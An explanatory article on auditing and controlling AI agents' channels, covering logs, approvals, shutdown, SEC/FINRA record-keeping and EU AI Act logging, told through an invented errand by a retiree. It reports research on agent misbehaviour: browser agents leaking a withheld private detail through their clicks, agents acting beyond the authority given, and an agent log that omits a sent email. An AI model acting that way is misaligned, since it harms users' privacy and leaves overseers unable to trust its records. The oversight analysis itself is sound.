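# Auditing and controlling the communication channels of AI agents that act for users

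## What the channels are and who needs to see or control them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions, not only by answering questions. For example, it can cancel a hotel booking on the hotel's website rather than just explain how to do it. An agent's channels are the routes by which it receives instructions or acts on the world, such as an email account, a browser session, a connection to other software, or a payment message. Auditing these channels means recording what passes through them and letting someone examine the records, and controlling them means deciding what may pass. Both matter more for ordinary errands when an agent does them, because the user may know only the outcome, while people who send an email or place an order themselves know what they did.

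Companies and researchers differ on what separates agents from ordinary software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025. To count as an agent, a product had to do most of a task without continuous input, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded requests of different kinds. A tool call is a structured request from an agent to other software, such as "send this email" or "read this file".

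### The channels, from the user outwards

The first channel is between the user and the agent. It carries the user's instructions, the files she attaches, the agent's questions and her approvals. A record of it could contain the exact wording of a request, the time, and any limit she set. Anyone who later has to judge whether the agent overstepped will want this record first, because it is the only place where the user's intention appears in her own words.

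Users easily overlook another channel, the one between the agent and the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system and supplies it to others. The provider usually runs the model on its own servers, so the agent has to send those servers whatever the model needs to read. For a browser agent, that includes screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the company's browser agent takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. When the software screens its own actions for risk, Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of the check. In a small formative study for *PrivWeb* (2025), a privacy add-on for web agents, the 15 participants frequently misunderstood what agents did with their data.

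Tools are the next channel. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Tool calls are well suited to logs, the records software writes automatically as it runs, because each call has a definite form, with a named tool, a recipient or amount, and a reply. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that logs of security-critical actions include the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome of the decision. The laws and standards the paper reviews call for logs but don't define a format for an agent session, so an outsider may be unable to compare two providers' logs even if each is good.

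A message to a shop's website or a person's inbox creates a second record, held by a third party who may not know that software sent the message. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI, and six explicitly presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

An agent can also disclose information through its actions, without sending a message. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents that read something private on one website and then did a task on another. In one scenario, the agent had read the user's affiliation, which the user had asked it to withhold. In 90.3% of sessions, it then picked the route on the second site that matched the affiliation, revealing it. The second site would record this as a click, so to recognise the leak, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read earlier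 on a different channel.

The last channel connects agents to each other. Six of the indexed products, all sold to businesses, supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a shared format for these exchanges. Each side can log the exchange, using its own clock and following its own rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing audit rules are designed for one application and one transaction, but that finding out who authorised an action on this channel, on what basis and for what purpose, requires combining logs from several agents and organisations.

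### A running example: Maria pays the roofer

Maria, who is 74, asks her agent to sell $5,000 of a fund and pay a roofer. The agent has access to her email, browser and brokerage account. Her investment adviser's firm uses its own agent to answer client messages. Her son holds her power of attorney, which authorises him to act for her in financial matters. The adviser and the son are both fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in her interest.

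The brokerage step closely resembles a service already on the market. Robinhood (2026), a US broker, announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own agents to trade and to make credit card purchases. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, a connected agent could read balances, positions and order history, but the first version supported only stock trading. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July. Maria could not use Claude in Chrome for this step, however, because Anthropic prohibits it from making investment transactions.

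Her one request could produce the following trail.

| Step | What a record could contain | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Maria gives the instruction | Her words, the time, the $5,000 limit | The agent's provider; perhaps her own device |
| The agent looks for the roofer's invoice in her email | The search, the messages it opened, the text it passed to the model | The provider; the email company, perhaps only as a note of access |
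| The agent asks the adviser's firm about the sale, and the firm's agent replies | Both messages, and the steps behind the reply | The provider and the firm hold the messages; the firm or its own supplier holds the steps |
| Maria taps "approve" | The tap, the time, the proposal on her screen | The provider |
| The agent places the order | Account, fund, amount, credential, price | The broker; the provider has the request and reply |
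| The agent sends the payment | Payee, amount, time | The paying institution and the roofer's bank |
| The agent emails the roofer | The message and its delivery | The email company; the roofer |

Her son holds none of this. Who writes each record matters as much as what it contains. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Three logs bear on the claim: the agent's own, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail gateway through which every outgoing message must pass. For one email, all three agree, and the permission server recorded a user's approval four seconds before delivery. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway recorded a delivery, but the permission server has no matching approval. If the server's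 log is complete, this email refutes the firm's claim. The chat confirmation shows only that the interface registered a click under someone's account. In another variation, the gateway's log shows four emails and the agent's log shows three.

Zhao also proves, within an explicit model, that no sound rule can confirm such a claim from the audited party's records alone, because the same records would exist if the agent had left a violation out of them. The evidence of Maria's approval has this weakness. The broker can establish that a sale took place, but only the provider's log can help settle whether she agreed to it, and a dispute would be about the provider's own software.

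### Rights to see and rights to stop

Audit rights are rights to have a record made, have it kept, read it, and get an explanation of it. A person can have some of these without the others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, gives an example. The company kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A limited number of its staff and contractors could read the material for purposes such as investigating abuse or handling legal matters. Business customers had a separate compliance log, where an employer could read a worker's conversation with the agent but not the agent's individual actions.

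Explaining an agent's decisions is even harder. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a deployment in regulated finance, where a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the consumer its principal reasons. Most agent frameworks produced logs good enough for debugging, but without extra software, none produced a record of each decision that the lender could use to state those reasons.

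Control rights are the rights to approve an agent's actions, limit what it can do, pause it, and revoke its authority so that its credentials stop working. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes a system that combines limits with approval. The customer funds a separate account for the agent, which caps what it can spend there, and she reviews each trade unless she turns approvals off. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes similar controls in the browser that replaced OpenAI's withdrawn agent. By default, the agent asks before it uses a website, and consequential actions need a separate confirmation whatever the setting.

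Pausing an agent does not necessarily revoke its access. It can still hold a working access token, the digital credential that lets software use an account without the password. Maria can stop the agent in its app, but the broker decides whether the token still gives access to her account. Her son can neither stop the agent nor revoke the token unless one of the companies recognises his authority. In the index, 20 of 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that ran autonomously had none. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once.

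Developers have written much more about monitoring agents than about stopping them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and technical documents on agents. It found a clear account of monitoring or action traces in 37, of a checkpoint before consequential actions in 6, of a way to undo or repair an action in 2, and of a way to challenge one in 1. One researcher did most of the coding, the sample was hand-picked, and the counts cover what the documents describe, not what products can do. Still, the gap is wide, and it appeared in both research papers and other documents. With only a monitoring feed, Maria would see $5,000 leave her account but would not be prompted before it left.

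### Who needs what, and where the needs collide

A user needs a short, clear account of the actions that mattered and of what she can still change. *Right to History* (2026) goes further, arguing that people should be entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what an agent does on their own hardware, with any later changes to the record detectable. It concedes that on a personal computer no company controls the log, and the user becomes provider, operator and overseer at once. Few people would want all three roles just to arrange a roof repair.

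Regulators look across many customers and firms, so they need an audit trail and have little use for screenshots of one customer's inbox. An audit trail is a set of logs complete and reliable enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. It must link each action to the permission and policy in force at the time, and the firm must not be able to discard it early.

Fiduciaries use the log and are also checked by it. The adviser's firm needs to show what its agent told Maria's agent and why. Her son needs to see enough to notice if the agent is draining her savings, and he needs a way to halt it if she can no longer judge for herself. Because he could also be the one draining them, the log has to distinguish his instructions from hers, and neither he nor the adviser should be able to edit it. Shi and DiFranzo add outsiders who never chose to deal with an agent, such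 as the roofer, who needs to know which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction if the payment goes wrong.

The deepest conflict is between full records and privacy. A complete trace of Maria's errand could include her balances, a doctor's letter that was open in another message, and emails from neighbours who never consented to being recorded. Keeping all of this conflicts with data minimisation, the rule that nobody should collect or keep more personal data than the purpose needs. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the new risks of agents include processing more personal information than a task requires and, with personal assistants, concentrating it in one place.

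One remedy, from Shi and DiFranzo, is to give each audience its own limited view, tied to a common identifier for the action. This controls who reads what, but the full record still exists, and whoever holds it becomes the obvious target for theft or a subpoena. Zhao proposes that the independent second record keep only the fields needed to test a stated claim. That reduces what could be stolen or subpoenaed, but someone has to know in advance which claim will be tested. The leak in the *AgentTell* experiment would probably not show up in such a limited log, because the evidence was in what the agent had read.

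Maria has a reasonable right to delete her chat, but doing so may destroy the evidence her son would need a year later to show that the agent misled her. More approval prompts give her more control until she starts approving them without reading, which is why Shi and DiFranzo would save them for steps that are hard to reverse. Stopping the agent can also do harm. If her son halts it after it sells the fund but before it pays the roofer, Maria will have sold her investment without paying for the work.

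### The Singapore baseline

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, is the nearest thing to an international baseline. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include AI companies and government institutes. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The one on auditability says that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards.

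In the text's division of work, agent developers build the logging of inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of reasoning such as plans the agent rejected. They also build the screens where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work, adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and monitor them for signs of trouble. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, is responsible for a coherent trail across organisations.

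This fits a company with an IT department better than it fits Maria. The adviser's firm is a deployer and can do a deployer's share, but nobody has that role on her side unless the provider takes it on. There may be no orchestration layer between her agent and the firm's, only two systems exchanging messages, in which case nobody is responsible for the shared duty. The principle also does not define who counts as an authorised party or set a retention period (how long someone must, or may, keep a record). A separate principle, interruptibility, covers stopping an agent and requires a mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with.

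Laws, court orders and product designs fill these gaps in different ways, and the same questions apply to all of them:

- What is in the log, and which actions or channels does it miss?
- Who holds it, and is that also the party whose conduct is in doubt?
- Who may read it, in full or in part, and on whose authority?
- How long must the holder keep it, and who can have it deleted sooner?
- Who can stop the agent, and does stopping it also cut off its access to the accounts?

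## US brokers and advisers: record-keeping rules applied to AI agents

Securities firms in the United States have had to keep copies of their business messages for decades, under one of the oldest working systems for auditing communications. The two main rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Rule 17a-4 covers brokers and dealers, who trade securities for customers or on their own account. Rule 204-2, adopted in 1961, covers investment advisers registered with the SEC. In the running example, Rule 17a-4 applies to Maria's broker and Rule 204-2 applies to her adviser's firm. Under both rules, the firm makes and stores the records, and the regulator may inspect them. Neither rule mentions AI agents, so firms have to work out how wording meant for letters and memos applies to software that drafts and sends messages by itself.

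### Which messages firms must keep

Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep the communications it receives and sends, including internal memos, that relate to its "business as such", but doesn't define the phrase. In a 1997 release on electronic messages, the SEC explained that whether a broker must keep a message depends on its content, not its medium. Many office messages fall somewhere between an email about a customer's order, which clearly counts, and one about lunch, which clearly doesn't. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC, the brokers' and asset managers' trade association SIFMA argues that the duty has grown to cover almost every kind of electronic message. SIFMA wants the SEC to exempt emojis and notes such as "I am running late".

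Rule 204-2 requires an adviser to keep written communications on certain subjects: advice it gives or proposes to give, money or securities moving in or out, orders, and investment performance. The adviser must also write a memorandum of each order it places and each instruction it receives to buy or sell. The memorandum has to identify the person at the firm who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. This requirement is hard to apply if an agent did both.

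Brokers must keep communications for three years, and advisers for five years from the end of the fiscal year in which they made the last entry. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. According to SIFMA, firms registered as both broker and adviser can't practically separate the two kinds of message, so they keep everything for the longer period. Both periods are far longer than the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for automatic logs. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025) reports an SEC estimate that the average broker spends 254 hours a year complying with Rule 17a-4 alone.

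### How firms store records and who can get at them

Before the SEC amended Rule 17a-4 in 2022, brokers had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They may now instead use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including, where applicable, which individual made it. They must also be able to recreate the original record. The audit-trail option suits agent logs better, because a broker can leave them in a working database instead of copying them to locked storage. Neither option requires a hash chain, which links entries mathematically so that later changes can be detected. Advisers have more freedom to choose the technology, but they must index their electronic records, protect them from loss and alteration, and limit who can access them.

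These safeguards start when a record enters the system, so they can't reveal a message that never entered it. The previous section described Zhao's proof that an audited party's own records can't confirm that it broke no rule, and that proof applies here too. The securities rules partly make up for this because the customer or another firm holds a second copy of many messages.

Rule 17a-4(i) requires an outside company that stores a broker's records to file an undertaking, a written promise to surrender them to the SEC on request. The 2022 amendments added a milder version for cloud companies whose customers can access their own records independently. These companies promise not to obstruct the SEC and to help it obtain the records. SIFMA wants the whole requirement abolished. It points out that cloud services generally prevent the provider from reading customers' records, that some providers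 refuse to sign, and that the SEC has rarely if ever used an undertaking to get documents.

The undertaking could become important for agents. Suppose a broker's agent runs on an AI provider's servers, which hold the only copy of its conversations with customers. If those conversations are required records, the provider is storing a broker's records and the undertaking applies to it. Advisers' suppliers don't have to file an undertaking, so if Maria's adviser uses the same provider, the SEC would normally have to get the conversations through the adviser's firm.

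SEC examiners can inspect the records of both brokers and advisers. FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, can also inspect brokers' records. Neither rule gives customers a right to read the records about themselves, but they may obtain those records through a lawsuit or arbitration, or if the firm agrees to hand them over.

### The off-channel cases

In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its employees had discussed business in personal texts, WhatsApp messages and private email that the firm had not kept. The SEC (2026) later counted 95 such actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, slightly more than the "over 90 cases" and $2.2 billion in SIFMA's letter. The actions covered more than 100 firms, because some involved several companies in one group. Some firms also had to hire an independent compliance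 consultant for two years and report how they disciplined their staff.

In September 2024, SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda criticised the agency's off-channel cases in a statement about the investment bank Qatalyst Partners. Qatalyst had given its staff company devices, monitored their messages, trained them, made them certify their compliance and disciplined those who broke the rules. The SEC still found a violation but imposed no penalty, because the bank had reported itself and corrected the problem. The commissioners' main criticism, as SIFMA summarises it, was that the off-channel cases had generally revealed only violations of the record-keeping rules themselves.

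Their criticism is now the SEC's official position. In April 2026, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, the agency said that the cases had identified no direct investor harm and were a misallocation of its resources and a misinterpretation of the securities laws.

The argument from harm is weaker than it looks because investigators usually find harm by reading messages, and in these cases the firms hadn't kept them. J.P. Morgan acknowledged in its settlement that its failures had deprived SEC staff of timely access to evidence, sometimes permanently. One reason for a strict standard is that only the firm can make sure it captures its employees' messages. If a written policy were enough, managers could sign it and go on texting. At J.P. Morgan, some of the people using personal devices were the supervisors responsible for stopping the practice. The critics have a stronger case about the size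 of the penalties and about firms like Qatalyst, which did nearly everything a regulator could ask and were still in breach.

SIFMA asked for a safe harbour, under which a firm with reasonable policies for keeping messages would not violate the rule when some went missing. SIFMA also wanted to limit the duty to messages about the substance of the business and to cut the time advisers must keep records to three years. The Investment Adviser Association and Investment Company Institute (2026), in *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements*, also supported a safe harbour. They said that every extra record adds to the risk clients face from data theft, and that AI makes this worse because it generates so much new data. They wanted the requirements to focus on records of advice, client interactions and transactions, and worried about having to capture internal messages that are "preliminary,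 deliberative, or duplicative".

In July 2026, the SEC put both rules on its agenda, with proposals due in October. The proposal for Rule 204-2 is meant to address the scope and burden of keeping electronic communications and "to account for certain technological developments", according to the plan quoted in Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The other proposal would clarify the phrase "business as such", according to Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026). ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) raised the possibility that it would remove the phrase.

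Neither proposal appears to have come out by early December. Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, reported on 2 October that the SEC had issued another item on the agenda, on the custody of client assets. Ropes & Gray had warned that the agency would very likely miss its dates. Until the SEC adopts changes, firms have to apply the existing rules to their agents, although the SEC has now disowned the largest campaign to enforce those rules.

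### What FINRA says about agents

FINRA has written more about agents than the SEC has. FINRA's rules bind its members, and it also publishes an annual oversight report on its examiners' findings and how firms might respond. *GenAI*, a chapter of the 2026 report, came out in December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the 2026 report was the first in the series to discuss the risks of AI agents.

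The chapter suggests that firms monitor an AI system's prompts and outputs. This "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", recording which model version was used and when, and having people check the outputs regularly. The version matters because providers change their models often. If a firm reruns an old prompt on a newer model, it may get a different answer and would learn little about why the original one was wrong.

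FINRA warns that AI agents may act beyond the scope and authority the user gave or meant to give them, and that a long chain of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace. Firms may wish to consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, monitor which systems and data it uses, restrict what it does, and decide where a person should be involved. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists the kinds of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including agents that talk to people in ordinary language and agents that devise trading strategies and execute the trades.

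FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms have told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. The report suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep detailed logs of what they do, and make clear who has the authority to shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, which would rule out the trade execution agents on Ruppert's list. This is much firmer than the previous year's advice to think about guardrails.

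None of this is binding. Ruppert's article carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements. *Key Takeaways from FINRA's 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, says the same of the 2026 report, but adds that the report is clearly designed as a roadmap for examinations and enforcement. A broker that ignores the advice on model versions doesn't break a rule by doing so, but an examiner may well ask about it after something goes wrong.

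Brokers have binding duties that apply to AI agents, because the rules cover a firm's business whatever technology it uses. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for that business, so a broker that uses an agent to answer customers must supervise the answers, although the rule doesn't prescribe how. The SEC's market-access rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Because it covers orders from software as well as from people, it is one of the few binding rules here that can stop an agent's action before it happens.

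### Is a prompt a record?

The SEC has not settled whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts and intermediate steps as records. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees advisers, said the agency had not clarified which electronic communications the record-keeping rule covers, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026). The answer probably differs for a prompt, an intermediate step and a message to another agent.

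SIFMA argues that firms shouldn't have to keep prompts because a communication needs people at both ends. It asked the SEC to exclude all inputs to and outputs from AI tools because these don't pass between natural persons, the legal term for human beings. On this view, typing a question into a chatbot is much like typing a formula into a spreadsheet. If a broker then sends the answer to a client, the firm keeps that message anyway, so keeping the prompt too adds cost and risk for little benefit.

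The argument that firms must keep prompts to AI agents can start from the SEC's own test, which looks at a communication's content. Suppose a broker writes to an agent, "Mrs Lee is retired and nervous about losses, so draft her a recommendation to move into bonds." If he sent the same words to a human assistant, the firm would have to keep them as an internal communication about its business. It would be strange if the duty disappeared because software did the assistant's job. The prompt also contains the reasons for the recommendation, which the letter to Mrs Lee may leave out.

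I think this is the better argument when a prompt gives the kind of instruction someone would give to staff, but it is much weaker when the prompt only asks for a fact or a spelling check.

Messages from clients are easier to classify. If a client asks the firm's chatbot a question about her investments, the firm has received a client communication and should keep both the question and the reply.

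An agent's intermediate steps are harder to fit into the rules. While preparing one reply, an agent may search a client's file, read a price list, write two drafts and discard one. The agent sends none of this to anyone, and these steps resemble the preliminary material that the two advisers' associations would rather not keep. But some steps have effects outside the firm, such as a tool call that places an order with a broker. An adviser must keep a record of that order even if the agent's software stores it in a technical log. Firms would therefore do better to classify an agent's steps by what they do than by where the software stores them.

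The case for keeping records is strongest for messages between agents. When an adviser's agent tells a client's agent that a sale fits the client's plan, the firm has sent written advice to someone outside it. The two associations themselves want the SEC to prioritise client interactions and transactions, yet SIFMA's draft wording could leave such messages out. For brokers, it covers messages between the firm's registered staff and customers who are natural persons, or those customers' "natural person agents". A message between two pieces of software has no registered staff member or natural person at either end. For advisers, the draft covers messages to a client who is a natural person, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that includes a message that reaches her through her software. SIFMA presumably wanted to spare firms from storing every chatbot query, but as more customers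 use agents to deal with their brokers, the wording could exempt a growing share of real business.

Firms may be repeating with chatbots the problem they had with employees' texting. An employee who pastes a client's details into a personal chatbot account creates a conversation that the firm can't see, supervise or retrieve. Debevoise calls this "off-channel GenAI usage" and recommends training staff and giving them approved tools. An approved tool helps only if it keeps the conversations, and firms still have to work out whether the rules require them to keep them.

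### What an adviser owes when an agent does the work

Advisers have another reason to keep good logs, because they are fiduciaries who owe clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC said the duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty means that an adviser may not put its own interests ahead of the client's and must disclose its conflicts fully and fairly. An adviser can't hand these duties over to software or its supplier, so bad advice from the firm's agent counts as the firm's own.

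The duty of care has no explicit logging requirement, but a firm that kept only its agent's replies would struggle to show that it had met the duty. A reply such as "this sale fits your plan" could follow a careful check of the client's circumstances or no check at all. Conflicts of interest are even harder to detect from the replies. A firm could use the standing instructions, which the agent reads before every conversation, to tell it to suggest the firm's own funds first. Each client would see a plausible recommendation, and an examiner would need the instructions to see the pattern.

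The SEC's compliance rule also requires advisers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations. The Advisers Act protects a firm from a charge of failing to supervise a person if it had good procedures and reasonably followed them. This protection was written with employees in mind. It is unclear how far it would help a firm whose AI agent caused a violation, since the agent is not a person and its advice is the firm's own.

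In a January 2026 speech about how advisers vote their clients' shares, Daly, an SEC official, welcomed AI as a help but said that models able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). The speech gives some indication of the SEC staff's view, but it is not a rule. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reported in August that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI.

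A sensible approach is to let the agent answer factual questions, such as how long a sale takes to settle, but hold any reply that amounts to a recommendation until a person has read it. Reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing a sample the next day would be too late for a client who has already sold. The firm would have to log who approved each recommendation and what that person saw.

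### The adviser's side of Maria's sale

Maria's agent asks her adviser's firm whether she should sell $5,000 of her fund to pay the roofer. The firm's agent looks up her file and replies that the sale fits her plan. Suppose the file still lists her as working, though she is 74, retired, and living partly on that fund. The reply would be wrong even though it reads well, and the firm's records would determine whether anyone could find out why.

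| In the firm's systems | Must the firm keep it under Rule 204-2? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The question from Maria's agent and the reply | Very probably, as written communications about advice | What the firm told her |
| The standing instructions to the firm's agent | Unsettled | Whether the firm steered its clients |
| The file entries the agent read and the drafts it discarded | Probably not, unless they form part of another required record | That it relied on the wrong employment status |
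| The version of the model | No specific requirement | Whether anyone could repeat the test |

If the exchange took place in June 2026 and the firm's fiscal year ends in December, the firm would have to keep the two messages until the end of 2031. The evidence of the actual mistake could disappear much sooner. Following FINRA's advice to store prompts, outputs and model versions would preserve some of that evidence, but FINRA oversees brokers, so the advice isn't addressed to Maria's adviser unless it is also registered as a broker.

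Rule 17a-3, the companion to Rule 17a-4, requires the broker's own record of the sale to note if a customer entered the order electronically. The record has no separate entry for a customer's agent, so it could look as if Maria had placed the order herself. A separate account for the agent, like the one Robinhood requires, would make clear that the agent placed it.

Maria can ask the firm for its messages, and so can her son if the firm accepts his power of attorney, but Rule 204-2 doesn't require the firm to provide them. An SEC examiner could demand them, but examiners look at samples and are unlikely to find a $5,000 sale unless the same error affected many clients. The firm has the power to stop its own agent. If it notices the outdated file an hour later and shuts the agent down, no more clients will get bad answers, but Maria's agent will already have its reply and may have placed the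 order.

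## The EU AI Act: automatic logs and the authorities' access to them

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate machines and toys. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act requires providers to build systems that can keep logs automatically, whereas US securities rules focus on messages. This duty covers only systems the Act classifies as "high-risk", such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, and it won't apply until December 2027. It doesn't cover most agents that run errands for one person.

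### What the system must be able to record

Article 12 regulates how high-risk systems are designed. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" for as long as it exists. The log must cover events that help reveal when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and events that help the provider monitor it after release and the deployer monitor it in use.

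The article lists minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider works out which events are relevant.

The Act has no similar list for agents, and the purposes in Article 12 don't include establishing who authorised an action. A provider could probably comply with a log that tracks faults and performance well but doesn't let an investigator tell whether anyone approved a payment.

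### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs their high-risk systems generate (SpringLex, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, 2024), and deployers have the same duty under Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

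Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If a lender runs a scoring agent on its own servers, the lender probably holds the log. If the agent runs in the provider's cloud, the provider does, and the lender may have only a summary screen. Neither article covers a log that belongs to someone else, such as a data company whose server the agent queried.

If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial institution, the institution keeps the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. Institutions that deploy an AI system also meet the Act's duty to monitor it by following their existing governance rules. A bank therefore does not need two archives, but the retention period depends on which financial rule a log falls under. Investment firms, for example, must keep data on client orders for five years. Legislators wrote most of these financial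 rules before agents existed.

### Who can read the log or stop the system

Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs under its control on a "reasoned request", meaning one that explains why the authority needs them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). The article doesn't require a court order, and the authority must treat what it obtains as confidential. Deployers have only a general duty to cooperate, so an authority that wants the copy held by a deployer such as a lender would rely on that duty and on its ordinary powers to inspect products on the market.

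The authority is usually a national market surveillance body, or the financial supervisor when a bank uses the system to provide financial services. For many agents, it would be the European Commission's AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for some sectors. An equality body investigating discrimination must request documents through the market surveillance authority, although it keeps any direct powers it has under other laws.

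The Act gives the people a system assesses no right to see its log. A lender must tell an applicant that it uses a high-risk system, and Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. She would have to rely on the lender's account of what the log contains, unless data protection law gives her access to the personal data in it.

The Act gives the power to stop a high-risk system to the person overseeing it, its deployer and the authorities, but not to the applicant. Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it safely. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. Authorities can order a company to correct a system or take it off the market.

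### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It doesn't list personal agents as a category.

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

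The draft deals with agents directly. If a lender uses one agent to collect bank statements, another to calculate an applicant's spare income and a third to draft a recommendation, the European Commission would assess them as one system, because together they influence a credit decision. It would do so even though each job looks clerical and the Act exempts some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The system would remain high-risk even if a loan officer approved each recommendation, because the Act treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them.

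Suppose Maria lives in the EU and considers borrowing the money for her roof instead of selling part of her fund. The draft would put the AI systems she might deal with in different categories.

| System | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's agent, which sells the fund and pays the roofer | No, unless its provider presents it as suitable for high-risk uses | The errand isn't on the list |
| The adviser's agent, which checks whether the sale suits her | Probably not | Assessing a product's suitability isn't credit scoring |
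| The lender's agent, which scores her for a home-repair loan | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
| Her own agent, which helps her complete the loan application | No | It takes no part in the lender's assessment |
| A broker's agent, used only to decide whether to lend against her shares | No | The draft doesn't count this kind of loan as an essential service |

If the lender in the loan application later accuses Maria of overstating her income, its log may contain the figure it received. But proving whether she typed that figure or her agent made it up would take a log that nobody was required to keep.

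Even if Maria's agent were classified as high-risk, only its provider could have a duty to keep logs. Maria would have none, because the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity.

Privacy is a good reason to leave out most personal agents, whose logs would mostly record hotel bookings and grocery orders. But the list sorts systems by purpose, regardless of how much an agent can spend. An agent with access to Maria's life savings therefore doesn't need a log, even though a system that scores her credit for a €500 loan does.

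### How marketing could change the answer

General-purpose agents could still count as high-risk because of how companies sell them. Under the draft's general principles, the European Commission would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applicants.

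The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that this may set a demanding standard, since many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment or public-sector decisions. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) concludes that companies offering agent platforms should exclude such uses throughout their technical documents, marketing and contracts.

The Commission has a point, because otherwise a company could sell its agent to recruiters while forbidding recruitment in the small print. But the rule is odd for personal agents, because a provider can avoid the logging duty by rewriting its brochures and contracts, without changing anything the agent does for Maria. Unless the provider does so, the duty could cover the agent's work on her roof repair because the same product also appeals to recruiters.

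A business that adapts a general-purpose agent can take on the provider's duties. For example, a lender that turns an office agent into a credit scorer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to make sure the system can write the required log.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

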